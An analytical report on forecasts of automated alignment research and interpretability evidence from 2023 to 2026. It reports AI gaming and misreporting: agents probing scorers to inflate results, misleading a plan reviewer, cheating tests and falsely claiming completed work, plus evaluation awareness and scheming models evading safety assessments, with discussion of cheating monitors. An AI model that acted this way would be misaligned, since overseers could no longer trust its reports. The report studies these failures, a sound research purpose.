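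These comparisons mostly compare models from the same period, and those models differ in size, developer and price. None of them tracks explainers over several years, and no study in the record uses one fixed test to compare the leading explainers of 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026.

OpenAI nearly supplied such a test. Its neuron study included "neuron puzzles", artificial cases with known explanations, and Bills and coauthors thank a colleague for providing a human baseline on them. Later researchers could have given the puzzles to each new model. Choi and coauthors reused 19 of them, but as worked examples in the explainer's prompt.

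Researchers could still build the series in retrospect fairly easily. Bills and colleagues released GPT-4's explanations, so current models could explain the same neurons from the same excerpts, and a single open-weight simulator could score the old and new explanations. Newer models may have seen the released explanations in training. As a check, researchers could also compare newer models with older open-weight ones at explaining a second set of neurons, from a less-studied model.

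The same could be done with agents, which can be given more kinds of test than a fixed pipeline. MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* describes agents meant to explain anything from single neurons to entire models. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also used their feature-labelling agent on neurons, in models trained to have few non-zero weights. The agent recovered neurons that people had found by hand, and its explanations had a mean accuracy of over 75 per cent. The benchmarks by Khan and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues could begin such a series if people keep running them unchanged.

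### DeepMind's change of goal

It is hard to keep a test unchanged when researchers change their minds about what they want to know. In early December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives two main reasons. Models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating directly, such as recognising when they are being tested, and the team was disappointed with the progress of the more ambitious work, including its own.

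Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were the main example. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations at a given level of sparsity, and later concluded that this work had taught it little about whether SAEs were useful. Nanda (2025) wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the metrics were mediocre but gave the team a number to improve. The team learned more once it tried SAEs on specific tasks. SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model, but they usually did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

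The case that Google DeepMind presents as an example to follow involved no labelling. In Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misbehaviour was 0 per cent, because it had become much better at noticing that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, one about being tested and one about a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The measured rate rose to about 8 per cent. SAE features did no better than this simple subtraction.

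If that is what success looks like, a rise or fall in feature-label scores would matter little. The team recommends judging research by "proxy tasks" instead, which researchers can measure today and which stand in for a larger safety goal. One example is finding a hidden objective that someone has trained into a model. The tests in the record also moved in this direction between 2023 and 2026, from labels to audits. Some of that shift therefore reflects a judgement about usefulness, as well as what the agents had become able to do.

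Proxy tasks have clear right answers more often than labels do, so their results could form a better series. But Google DeepMind also advises researchers to replace a proxy when it stops tracking the real goal, because people can learn to do well on the proxy without getting closer to the goal. This is sound advice for research, but each replacement would end the series.

Other researchers haven't all made the same choice. Google DeepMind itself calls complete reverse-engineering one reasonable bet among several, and Barez and colleagues list pragmatic, ambitious and automated interpretability as three of six separate orientations. They also propose a common framework for evaluating claims across the field. It would make those claims easier to compare only if groups with different goals used it.

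### Volume, cost and the number of steps

A few quantities do have a usable trend, though none of them measures how good the explanations are.

The number of neurons or features explained rose quickly at first. Bills and colleagues explained 307,200 neurons in 2023, and by late 2024 researchers had pipelines for explaining millions of features. Later studies that used agents had much smaller samples. Han and colleagues tested 120 features, and Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison with experts covered 27. The upward trend therefore holds for one-shot labelling, but not for the whole field.

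The cost of one-shot labelling also fell. EleutherAI estimates that its pipeline cut the cost of labelling the same 1.5 million GPT-2 features by a factor of 24 to 150, depending on the explainer. Cheaper models and cheaper methods both contributed.

Checking the labels can cost much more than writing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used EleutherAI's pipeline to label 540 features for about $50, $45 of which went on scoring. Using agents costs even more. At the $0.39 each that Parkhamchuk and Payne paid for their cheapest features, 1.5 million would cost $585,000, nearly three times the price of the old method. A falling cost per label is therefore weak evidence about the cost of an investigation.

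Researchers have also handed more steps to AI. In 2023 AI mainly gathered examples and wrote a hypothesis, and by 2026 it also designed interventions and chose what to investigate. Agents can now carry out some investigations, which Google DeepMind counts among the field's real gains.

However, this count measures what agents attempt, not how well they do it. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent had a steering tool but rarely used it. Khan and colleagues think the immediate value of circuit agents is in assisting human researchers, and want failed or incomplete experiments to stay visible so that people can review them. The steps also aren't equally hard. People still choose the question and judge whether the answer matters, and the pace at which agents took on the steps in between doesn't indicate how long those two will take.

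A common unit would make the results easier to compare. Human working time is the obvious candidate, since METR already uses it for its time horizons. Choi and colleagues timed their expert at 3.6 minutes per neuron, and one researcher in Anthropic's auditing game found the decisive documents in 90 minutes. But Khan and colleagues report no human times for circuits, and Tan and colleagues report none for finding features, so most of the results can't yet be converted to human working time.

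## Forecasts of automated alignment research and the measurements behind them (2023 to 2026)

Some of the best-known forecasts of when AI will do research are based on METR's time horizons. Other forecasts are based on how much AI speeds up programmers or on AI companies' revenue. The forecasts also differ in what they predict, and of the dated forecasts and targets below, only OpenAI's from 2023 is specifically about alignment research.

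### What each forecast predicts

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published two months after the company's neuron study, announced a new team that would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. The team had four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, so it would have needed the automated researcher some time before then. OpenAI called this goal incredibly ambitious and did not estimate the probability of success.

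Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that the team has since collapsed. Jan Leike, who co-led it, now leads alignment science at Anthropic. He still hopes to build a model that does alignment research as well as people do, and considers this much easier than aligning systems smarter than people. He gives no date for it in the article.

OpenAI's current targets are for AI research in general. According to The Information, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said on a livestream in late 2025 that the company expected to have AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and AI capable of more advanced research by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it has met the September target. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher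 a few days.

People at OpenAI still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Their work is well short of substantial alignment research. OpenAI also expects that an automated AI researcher will be able to work on alignment, which assumes that its abilities carry over to work that is harder to check.

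The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its milestones on what an AI company would prefer. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. At a higher milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, a company would rather have only these AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

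The latest dates come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Source | Milestone | Date |
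|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Core problems of superintelligence alignment solved | By July 2027 (goal) |
| OpenAI, late 2025 | Research intern | September 2026 (the company says it met this) |
| OpenAI, late 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (median) |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 (median) |
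| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Superforecasters, June 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 (median) |
| Experts, June 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 (median) |

The forecasts differ in large part because they predict different milestones. An Automated Coder could write all the software for an alignment study without being able to choose the study or interpret its results. AGI, as the institute defines it, would have to outperform most professionals in law and accounting as well as in research, so AI could do substantial alignment research years before it met that definition. The superhuman AI researcher is the closest match to automated alignment research, but a company might prefer such a system because it makes models more capable, even if its alignment research were poor.

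### METR's time horizons

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project considered METR's time horizons the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI would automate coding. METR times skilled people on a fixed set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results to estimate how long a task takes people when the model completes it half the time. Unlike the interpretability scores, these results share one set of tasks and one unit, the time skilled people take, which serves as a human baseline.

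If the horizon grows from *H*₁ to *H*₂ over a period Δ*t*, its doubling time is

*T* = Δ*t* × log 2 / log(*H*₂ / *H*₁)

METR's time horizon figures are 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released 29 months later. That is about a 61-fold increase, or 5.9 doublings, which gives a doubling time of just under five months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses many models instead of two, and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019.

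The forecast depends heavily on the choice of trend. Suppose a model had a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 and the milestone is a working year, or 2,000 hours. Getting there takes seven doublings, which would end in late 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days and in late 2029 if it doubles every 196 days. The April forecasts used median doubling times of 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland), and Lifland's would give late 2028.

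Defining the milestone also requires judgement. Kokotajlo had assumed that an Automated Coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80 per cent of the time. In April he lowered this to one-year tasks because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier. By August the AI Futures Project said it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

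In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and said that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Longer tasks could extend the series, but it would still mainly measure performance on well-defined work.

### Coding speed and revenue

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways of dating the Automated Coder. Their favourite uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the simple version of the model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

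months remaining = *T* × log₂((*U*target − 1) / (*U*now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. These give a ratio of 19 to 1, or 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months and give a date of about May 2028.

Estimates of the current uplift vary widely. Anthropic's employees put theirs at 4 in an April 2026 survey, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. If the true uplift in August was 1.04 and nothing else changed, the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2030.

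The estimate of the doubling time is no more reliable. It comes largely from surveys in which Anthropic staff reported an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026. But the earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the later one is a geometric mean. Taken at face value, they imply that uplift minus 1 doubles every two months. The forecasters corrected this to about 3.5 months because the latest model was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months because two researchers he respects thought growth was slower.

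The other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to the level that the forecasters guess would accompany an Automated Coder. All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be, because the same few people chose the parameters for all three methods. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

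Their August dates were slightly earlier than those from April and assumed that development would go as fast as technically feasible. That assumption did not hold in 2026, when OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It later restricted work on its Astra model, though it moved much of the freed computing power to other models.

### Faster research at Anthropic

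Anthropic publishes a more direct measure, the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The index rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The index covers AI research and development as a whole, so it could rise without much change in alignment research.

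A METR investigation at Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecasts much more in November than it had in August. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and its guess that AI is responsible for around 80 per cent of the acceleration. The forecasters had not expected this so soon. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, thought there was only a 50 per cent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. All of the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027.

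This forecast depends heavily on an uncertain number. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The bottom of METR's range would therefore not be very surprising. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might slow progress, so outsiders can't check the part of the investigation that matters most for extrapolation. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, although they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

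None of these forecasts uses interpretability results as an input. OpenAI's 2023 plan included automated interpretability only as a way to check the automated researcher for problems. The AI Futures Project's three methods use time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. Its forecasters also looked at a test of research taste, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on verifiable tasks. Alignment appears only as a possible obstacle. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thinks AI systems' poor judgement and misalignment might delay even the Automated Coder.

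### Agents on weak-to-strong supervision

A few experiments have tested agents on alignment research itself. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot answers was better. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

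PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The student is the strong model trained on the weak teacher's answers, and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the ceiling 80, the PGR is 0.75, because the student recovers 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents worked 800 hours in total, whereas two people working eight hours a day for seven days would work 112. The agents were also free to invent methods rather than adapt published ones.

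The 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some found correct answers by changing their answer to one test question and checking whether the score went up. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, but even an agent that doesn't cheat will benefit from luck if it keeps the best of many attempts.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports more reliable results on other tasks. The best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, twice the human baseline for code. The other method Anthropic tried scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse.

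Anthropic also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. In its announcement, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but in the full write-up Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78 and report a gain of half a point, within the noise. The method with a PGR of 0.97 was therefore apparently not tested this way. The tested method relied on the larger model's initial preferences between answers, which were too weak to be useful, and the researchers tried only one simple way of eliciting them.

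People chose the problem and also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and reached a bit less than three times the human baseline. More detailed instructions didn't help, and a fixed workflow made the agents perform worse.

One of their methods used interpretability and reached a PGR of 0.93. It trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads the strong model's activations, to find a direction separating true from false without labels. Training then gives more weight to examples where the probe agrees with the weak teacher. The PGR measures how much this improves the strong model, so it is only indirect evidence that the direction represents truth.

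### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's August 2026 study, in which agents trained known alignment failures out of small open models, put five Claude Opus 4.8 agents on each failure for up to 48 hours. For each proposed method, they could train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark it measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

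share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall result is the geometric mean of these shares, which punishes uneven progress. Closing 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third gives an ordinary average of 63 per cent but a geometric mean of 43. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, give these results for the best methods:

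| Failure | Share of gap closed (%) |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96 |
| Deception | 82 |
| Prompt injection | 79 |
| Jailbreaks | 67 |
| Social bias | 60 |
| Privacy violation | 57 |
| Power seeking | 41 |
| Hallucination | 40 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39 |
| Sycophancy | 26 |

For all ten failures, the top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are better evidence of generalisation than those of the April study.

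The agents mostly refined published techniques. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and Anthropic says the agents used steering to produce cleaner examples. A sycophancy run closed 29.4 per cent of the gap with an initial literature review and 20.7 per cent without one, though each condition had only one run.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65 per cent of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. So agents can get large gains on a production-scale model when they work on it directly instead of transferring a method from a small one. But the agent was optimising for the audit that produced these scores, which covered only the ten failures.

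### The comparison with 28 researchers

Anthropic also paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods. Each had up to eight hours, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted ideas they couldn't run, while the agents saw a score after every attempt. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

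This lack of feedback probably hurt the human ideas a lot. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check that the model had kept its general abilities. Someone who could run just one experiment would have seen the damage and might have fixed it.

Anthropic's main figure for deception compares averages, which makes the gap between agents and humans look especially large. On average, the agents closed 85 per cent across several runs and the human proposals closed 20 per cent. But Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20 per cent better than the best human one, so the best human idea must have closed between 60 and 70 per cent, without any testing.

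Another result is better evidence on whether agents need guidance. The researchers started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and both groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, although different starting points had helped in April. But the newer agents also had a literature survey, so earlier human work still guided both groups.

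### Cheating and a narrower title

A monitor flagged 39 of the study's 1,601 runs, or 2.4 per cent, for cheating. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of the benchmarks in their training data or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. The reported results exclude all the flagged methods. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor was Claude Opus 4.8 itself and could miss cheating that an agent didn't describe in its reasoning.

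The study's later version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The new title drops the word "Reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure. The claim that the methods preserve general capability was also weakened to "largely" preserve. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten models, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The capability check did not flag these declines because it could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

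The narrower title matters for forecasting because agents need a score to optimize. A new or rare failure may have no benchmark, and some failures may appear only during days of autonomous work. An agent can't try hundreds of remedies if each one takes days to test. The researchers therefore expect that alignment could progress more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

### Research questions without a fixed score

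Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, also used in the August study, and did all the engineering themselves. The papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar result.

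Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may be harsh judges of someone else's work on their own question. But the contrast with the August study fits Bowkis and colleagues' distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. The same model found effective remedies when a program scored every attempt, but on an open-ended project it could do the engineering without producing research that experts accepted.

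In these two cases, people knew the questions well enough to reject the answers. Bowkis and colleagues worry about alignment research on questions that nobody understands that well. Agents could produce a convincing safety case with a serious error that neither people nor other agents notice, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work. The developer would then believe it had aligned its next model when it hadn't.

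## What the interpretability record implies for the forecasts

One could use the interpretability results to argue for either an early or a late estimate of when AI could do alignment research. Each argument is a chain of claims, some of which have much better evidence than others.

### The argument for an early date

To get from the interpretability record to an early date, you need four premises:

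1. Language models got better at interpretability between 2023 and 2026.
2. They did so mainly because the models themselves became more capable.
3. Interpretability tasks resemble the rest of alignment research.
4. The steps that people still do will improve as fast as the steps AI has taken over.

If all of these hold, AI's ability to do alignment research should improve at roughly the pace of general AI progress, which several forecasters expect to be very fast.

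Scores can't easily prove that models got better at interpretability, because the tests changed nearly every time. Even if models did improve, people's understanding of how models work may have fallen further behind what models can do. Barez and colleagues call this difference the "interpretability gap" and warn that it may widen as models grow. The tasks themselves are still evidence of progress. In 2023 GPT-4 described neurons from excerpts that a program had chosen, and by 2026 agents were planning and running interventions on circuits. But a forecaster can't work out how fast progress was by comparing an easy task with a harder one.

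The claim about the cause is less certain. Within single studies, the largest gains came from people's ideas, namely explaining better units and changing the scoring. Capability may matter more now that explainers design experiments, as the FIND tests suggested. Models may also have begun to supply such ideas themselves. Claude, for example, improved a sparse autoencoder, though partly with ideas it found in the researcher's code. That one case is weak support for a forecast, but if agents take over the search for better units, future gains from those units will be evidence for the causal claim.

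Some interpretability tasks resemble the rest of alignment research more than others. Nearly all the tasks in the record had an automatic score or a known answer. Wen and colleagues chose weak-to-strong supervision for their agents because it also has a score, and they say that most alignment research today lacks one. They conclude that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting.

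The researchers also answer the objection that progress on scored problems may not carry over to unscored ones. It would carry over if a strong model could reliably learn the right lesson from a weaker supervisor's flawed answers, because people could then train models on tasks that people judge imperfectly. That would require a general solution, and the one method the researchers tried in production training made no measurable difference.

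A score also doesn't remove the need for judgement. In Anthropic's August experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 ways of correcting an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best used just over 2,000 training examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and someone still has to judge how much that matters. These experiments are still much closer to alignment research than feature labelling is, so a forecaster should give them more weight.

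The claim that the remaining steps will improve as fast has the least support. Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why they might not. AI improves quickly on tasks where it can try something, observe the outcome and adjust, but alignment often involves a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback.

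An optimist can reply that models have learned to write well, although nobody can specify exactly what good writing is. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people can recognise good writing, so developers can train on their ratings. The same method won't work where the raters are often wrong. A better reply is that the remaining steps only have to become good enough by the forecast date, even if they improve more slowly. But the record contains little evidence on how quickly AI is improving at designing studies or judging results.

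This weakens only the inference from the scores for explaining neurons. It doesn't make early automation unlikely, because AI could become good at alignment research through training on code and mathematics, whatever happened to those scores.

### The argument for a late date

A sceptic can argue that if AI still struggles to explain single components after three years, it must be a long way from running whole alignment projects. Agents that ran their own experiments were often no better than one-shot labelling, and they were weak at planning tests that could have proved them wrong. Human experts still did better on some tasks, such as grouping the components of a circuit.

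Many of the agents ran on models that newer ones have since surpassed, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. This is a good reason to repeat the studies, but it isn't enough to predict the results. A stronger model would also write better one-shot labels, so replacing the model might raise the scores of both the agents and the one-shot labels and leave the difference between them unchanged. The newest agents in the record also still misread their own measurements.

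An optimist can also say that the scores have a ceiling, so a better explanation can't score higher. This is a strong reply to the tie between Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent and the Delphi pipeline, because the same scoring put the experts far below both. A test that misses the quality of an expert's explanation can't show that an agent's experiments were useless. But if the optimist is right, high label scores are little evidence of progress either. The reply also doesn't explain the result of Haklay and colleagues' weight-swapping test, where the agent did no better than the one-shot baseline although the published groups had left it plenty of room to improve.

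The sceptic's case is stronger for testing hypotheses, but agents' success at this step could appear to jump even if the skills it requires improve steadily. Suppose a useful causal test requires a clear prediction, a suitable intervention, working code, a correct reading of the numbers and a willingness to drop the hypothesis. An agent that gets each of these right 70 per cent of the time, independently, would get all five right in 17 per cent of attempts. At 90 per cent each, it would get all five right in 59 per cent of attempts.

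Some evidence suggests the parts are within reach. Transformer reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5 have found glaring problems that it failed to mention but identified as soon as they asked. Such an agent needs to apply an ability it already has. However, Ryan Greenblatt told Transformer that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out faults in their own work, because admitting a fault lowers the reward. Sceptics can also point out that if four of the five parts became perfect but the agent dropped a bad hypothesis only half the time, its overall success rate could not exceed 50 per cent.

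Experts outperform AI agents on some tasks, but Anthropic's agents beat people at weak-to-strong supervision. The circuit studies compared the results of whole human research projects with a single automated analysis by the agent, so a comparison with equal resources might come out differently.

Sceptics have good evidence that agents have not yet mastered causal tests in interpretability, but much weaker evidence about how long they will take to do so. The possibility of sudden improvement is mainly a reason for wider uncertainty rather than evidence for the optimists' earlier dates, because a jump could come in 2027 or in 2037.

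### A project with one slow part

A large speedup on some steps of a project can produce a much smaller speedup overall. Suppose a study takes 70 days of gathering examples, writing code and running experiments, and 30 days of choosing the question and judging the results. If AI makes the 70 days of work ten times faster, that work takes 7 days and the whole study takes 37 days instead of 100, which is about 2.7 times faster.

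In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and the rest stays the same,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 70%, ten times faster | 2.7 |
| 70%, a hundred times faster | 3.3 |
| 90%, ten times faster | 5.3 |
| 70%, ten times faster, and the other 30% twice as fast | 4.5 |

If 30 days of the work stay unchanged, automating the rest can make the study at most 3.3 times faster. Halving those 30 days would then save more time than making the automated work another ten times faster. Running many studies at once doesn't remove the limit if the 30 days are a researcher's own time, because each extra study needs another 30 days of it.

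Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, applied the same reasoning to alignment research in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview. He pictured AI taking over one type of task at a time rather than whole jobs. To get a lot of work out of such a system, he said, AI would have to do 99 or 99.9 per cent of the tasks, which would multiply research output by up to 1,000. This follows from the formula if the automated tasks take no human time, because people then do only 1 or 0.1 per cent of the original work and output rises 100-fold or 1,000-fold.

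The calculation assumes that the slow part takes as long as before. It could easily take longer, because agents produce more results for people to judge. If judging took 45 days in the example instead of 30, the study would be only 1.9 times faster.

It could also shrink. Researchers choose ideas carefully partly because a bad choice wastes weeks. If agents can try every idea in parallel, careful choice matters less, and Wen and colleagues suggest it is debatable whether agents working on a scored problem need research taste or only enough variety. This is plausible where a score can identify the best result, but without one, people would have to assess all the results themselves.

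By this calculation, AI could make alignment researchers two or three times as productive well before it does substantial alignment research as defined here, because the definition includes judging results. The interpretability agents are consistent with this, since they mostly took over the middle of a project. However, the 70/30 split is invented, and the real one probably varies a lot between benchmark studies and conceptual ones.

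### Errors that reviewers miss

The bottleneck calculation assumes that people do their part of a project slowly but correctly. Bowkis and colleagues question whether they do it correctly. They focus on what they call hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but not hard to supervise, because people do it reliably. People may, however, be consistently overconfident when they judge whether a set of experiments shows that a new model is safe.

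The argument starts from a plan in which each generation of AI helps align the next. AI agents and people study the coming model together and estimate the probability that it is scheming, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps assess its successor. The worry is that the estimate could be badly wrong without anyone noticing, even if no agent is sabotaging the work.

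One reason is that developers train agents on human approval. In an invented example, a body of research contains 100 errors, 80 obvious and 20 subtle. Training removes 90 per cent of the obvious ones, because reviewers mark them down, but only 10 per cent of the subtle ones. That leaves 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones. The research is much better overall, but reviewers miss most of the remaining errors. If the agents also produce ten times as much research, it contains 180 subtle errors, up from 20. Current models do make errors under pressure. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples.

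Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, or rely on arguments that people can't follow. Once agents design their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect every study that optimises for it.

The other main reason applies even if every study is correct. In an example from the paper, an agent produces ten studies, each suggesting that the next model isn't scheming, but all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose each study would give a reassuring result 90 per cent of the time for a safe model and 30 per cent of the time for a scheming one. Starting from even odds, ten independent reassuring results would lower the probability of scheming to about one in 59,000. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, each study would give a reassuring result 90 per cent of the time for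 either kind of model. The same ten results would then lower the probability only to about 9 per cent, and more studies of the same kind would hardly reduce it further.

Interpretability audits can share errors. Ten audits that use the same dictionary of features, for example, will all miss whatever the dictionary leaves out. Using agents from several developers would help with errors that come from shared weights, but not with those that come from shared methods or the reviewers' own biases.

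Other sciences have made errors of this kind and recovered. Physicists believed for decades in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't count on recovering the same way, because the correction might come only after a developer had deployed a dangerous model.

The main published reason for optimism is Leike's claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. He made it on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023, before the paper was published. In 2026 he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". The weak-to-strong experiment gives his claim about evaluation some support, because Wen and colleagues, including Leike, spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions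 than they would have needed to devise them.

The same experiment is also a warning, because the agents found shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data, such as assuming that the most common answer to a problem is the right one. None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts, and methods that used them also did well on the harder questions meant to catch overfitting. People eventually noticed, but this was an experiment with known answers, where mistakes did little harm. Wen and colleagues expect that training only for good outcomes will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, and they suggest training agents to keep their work understandable.

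Optimists also reply that people will probably go on reviewing the important results during a transition, so they could notice a recurring error and tell the agents to avoid it. They add that most of the small judgements in a study, such as what to plot, don't affect its conclusion, and that a developer that wants AI as good as its researchers can train on those researchers' own work, without relying on skills that nobody can demonstrate. The last reply is the most persuasive, but such training would also give the agents the researchers' blind spots. All three replies work better for errors that people can recognise once they look, and the dispute is largely about how many errors people can't recognise even then.

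Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways a developer could train agents for tasks that people judge badly. The first is to train on an easier task and hope the skill transfers, for example from predicting the results of existing honesty tests to designing a new one. But if the existing tests measure honesty poorly, the agent learns to predict the results of poor tests. The second is to split a hard judgement into easier ones that people check separately. Someone would still have to decide how relevant each experiment is and combine answers that aren't independent. Bowkis and colleagues say there has been minimal progress on this so far.

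This argument applies to forecasts of when AI will do *sound* alignment research, and to how much a developer should trust an announcement that AI has taken over the work. Even if the argument is right, AI could be doing most of the work by 2028, and that work could contain serious errors that nobody has found.

### Updating between an early and a late hypothesis

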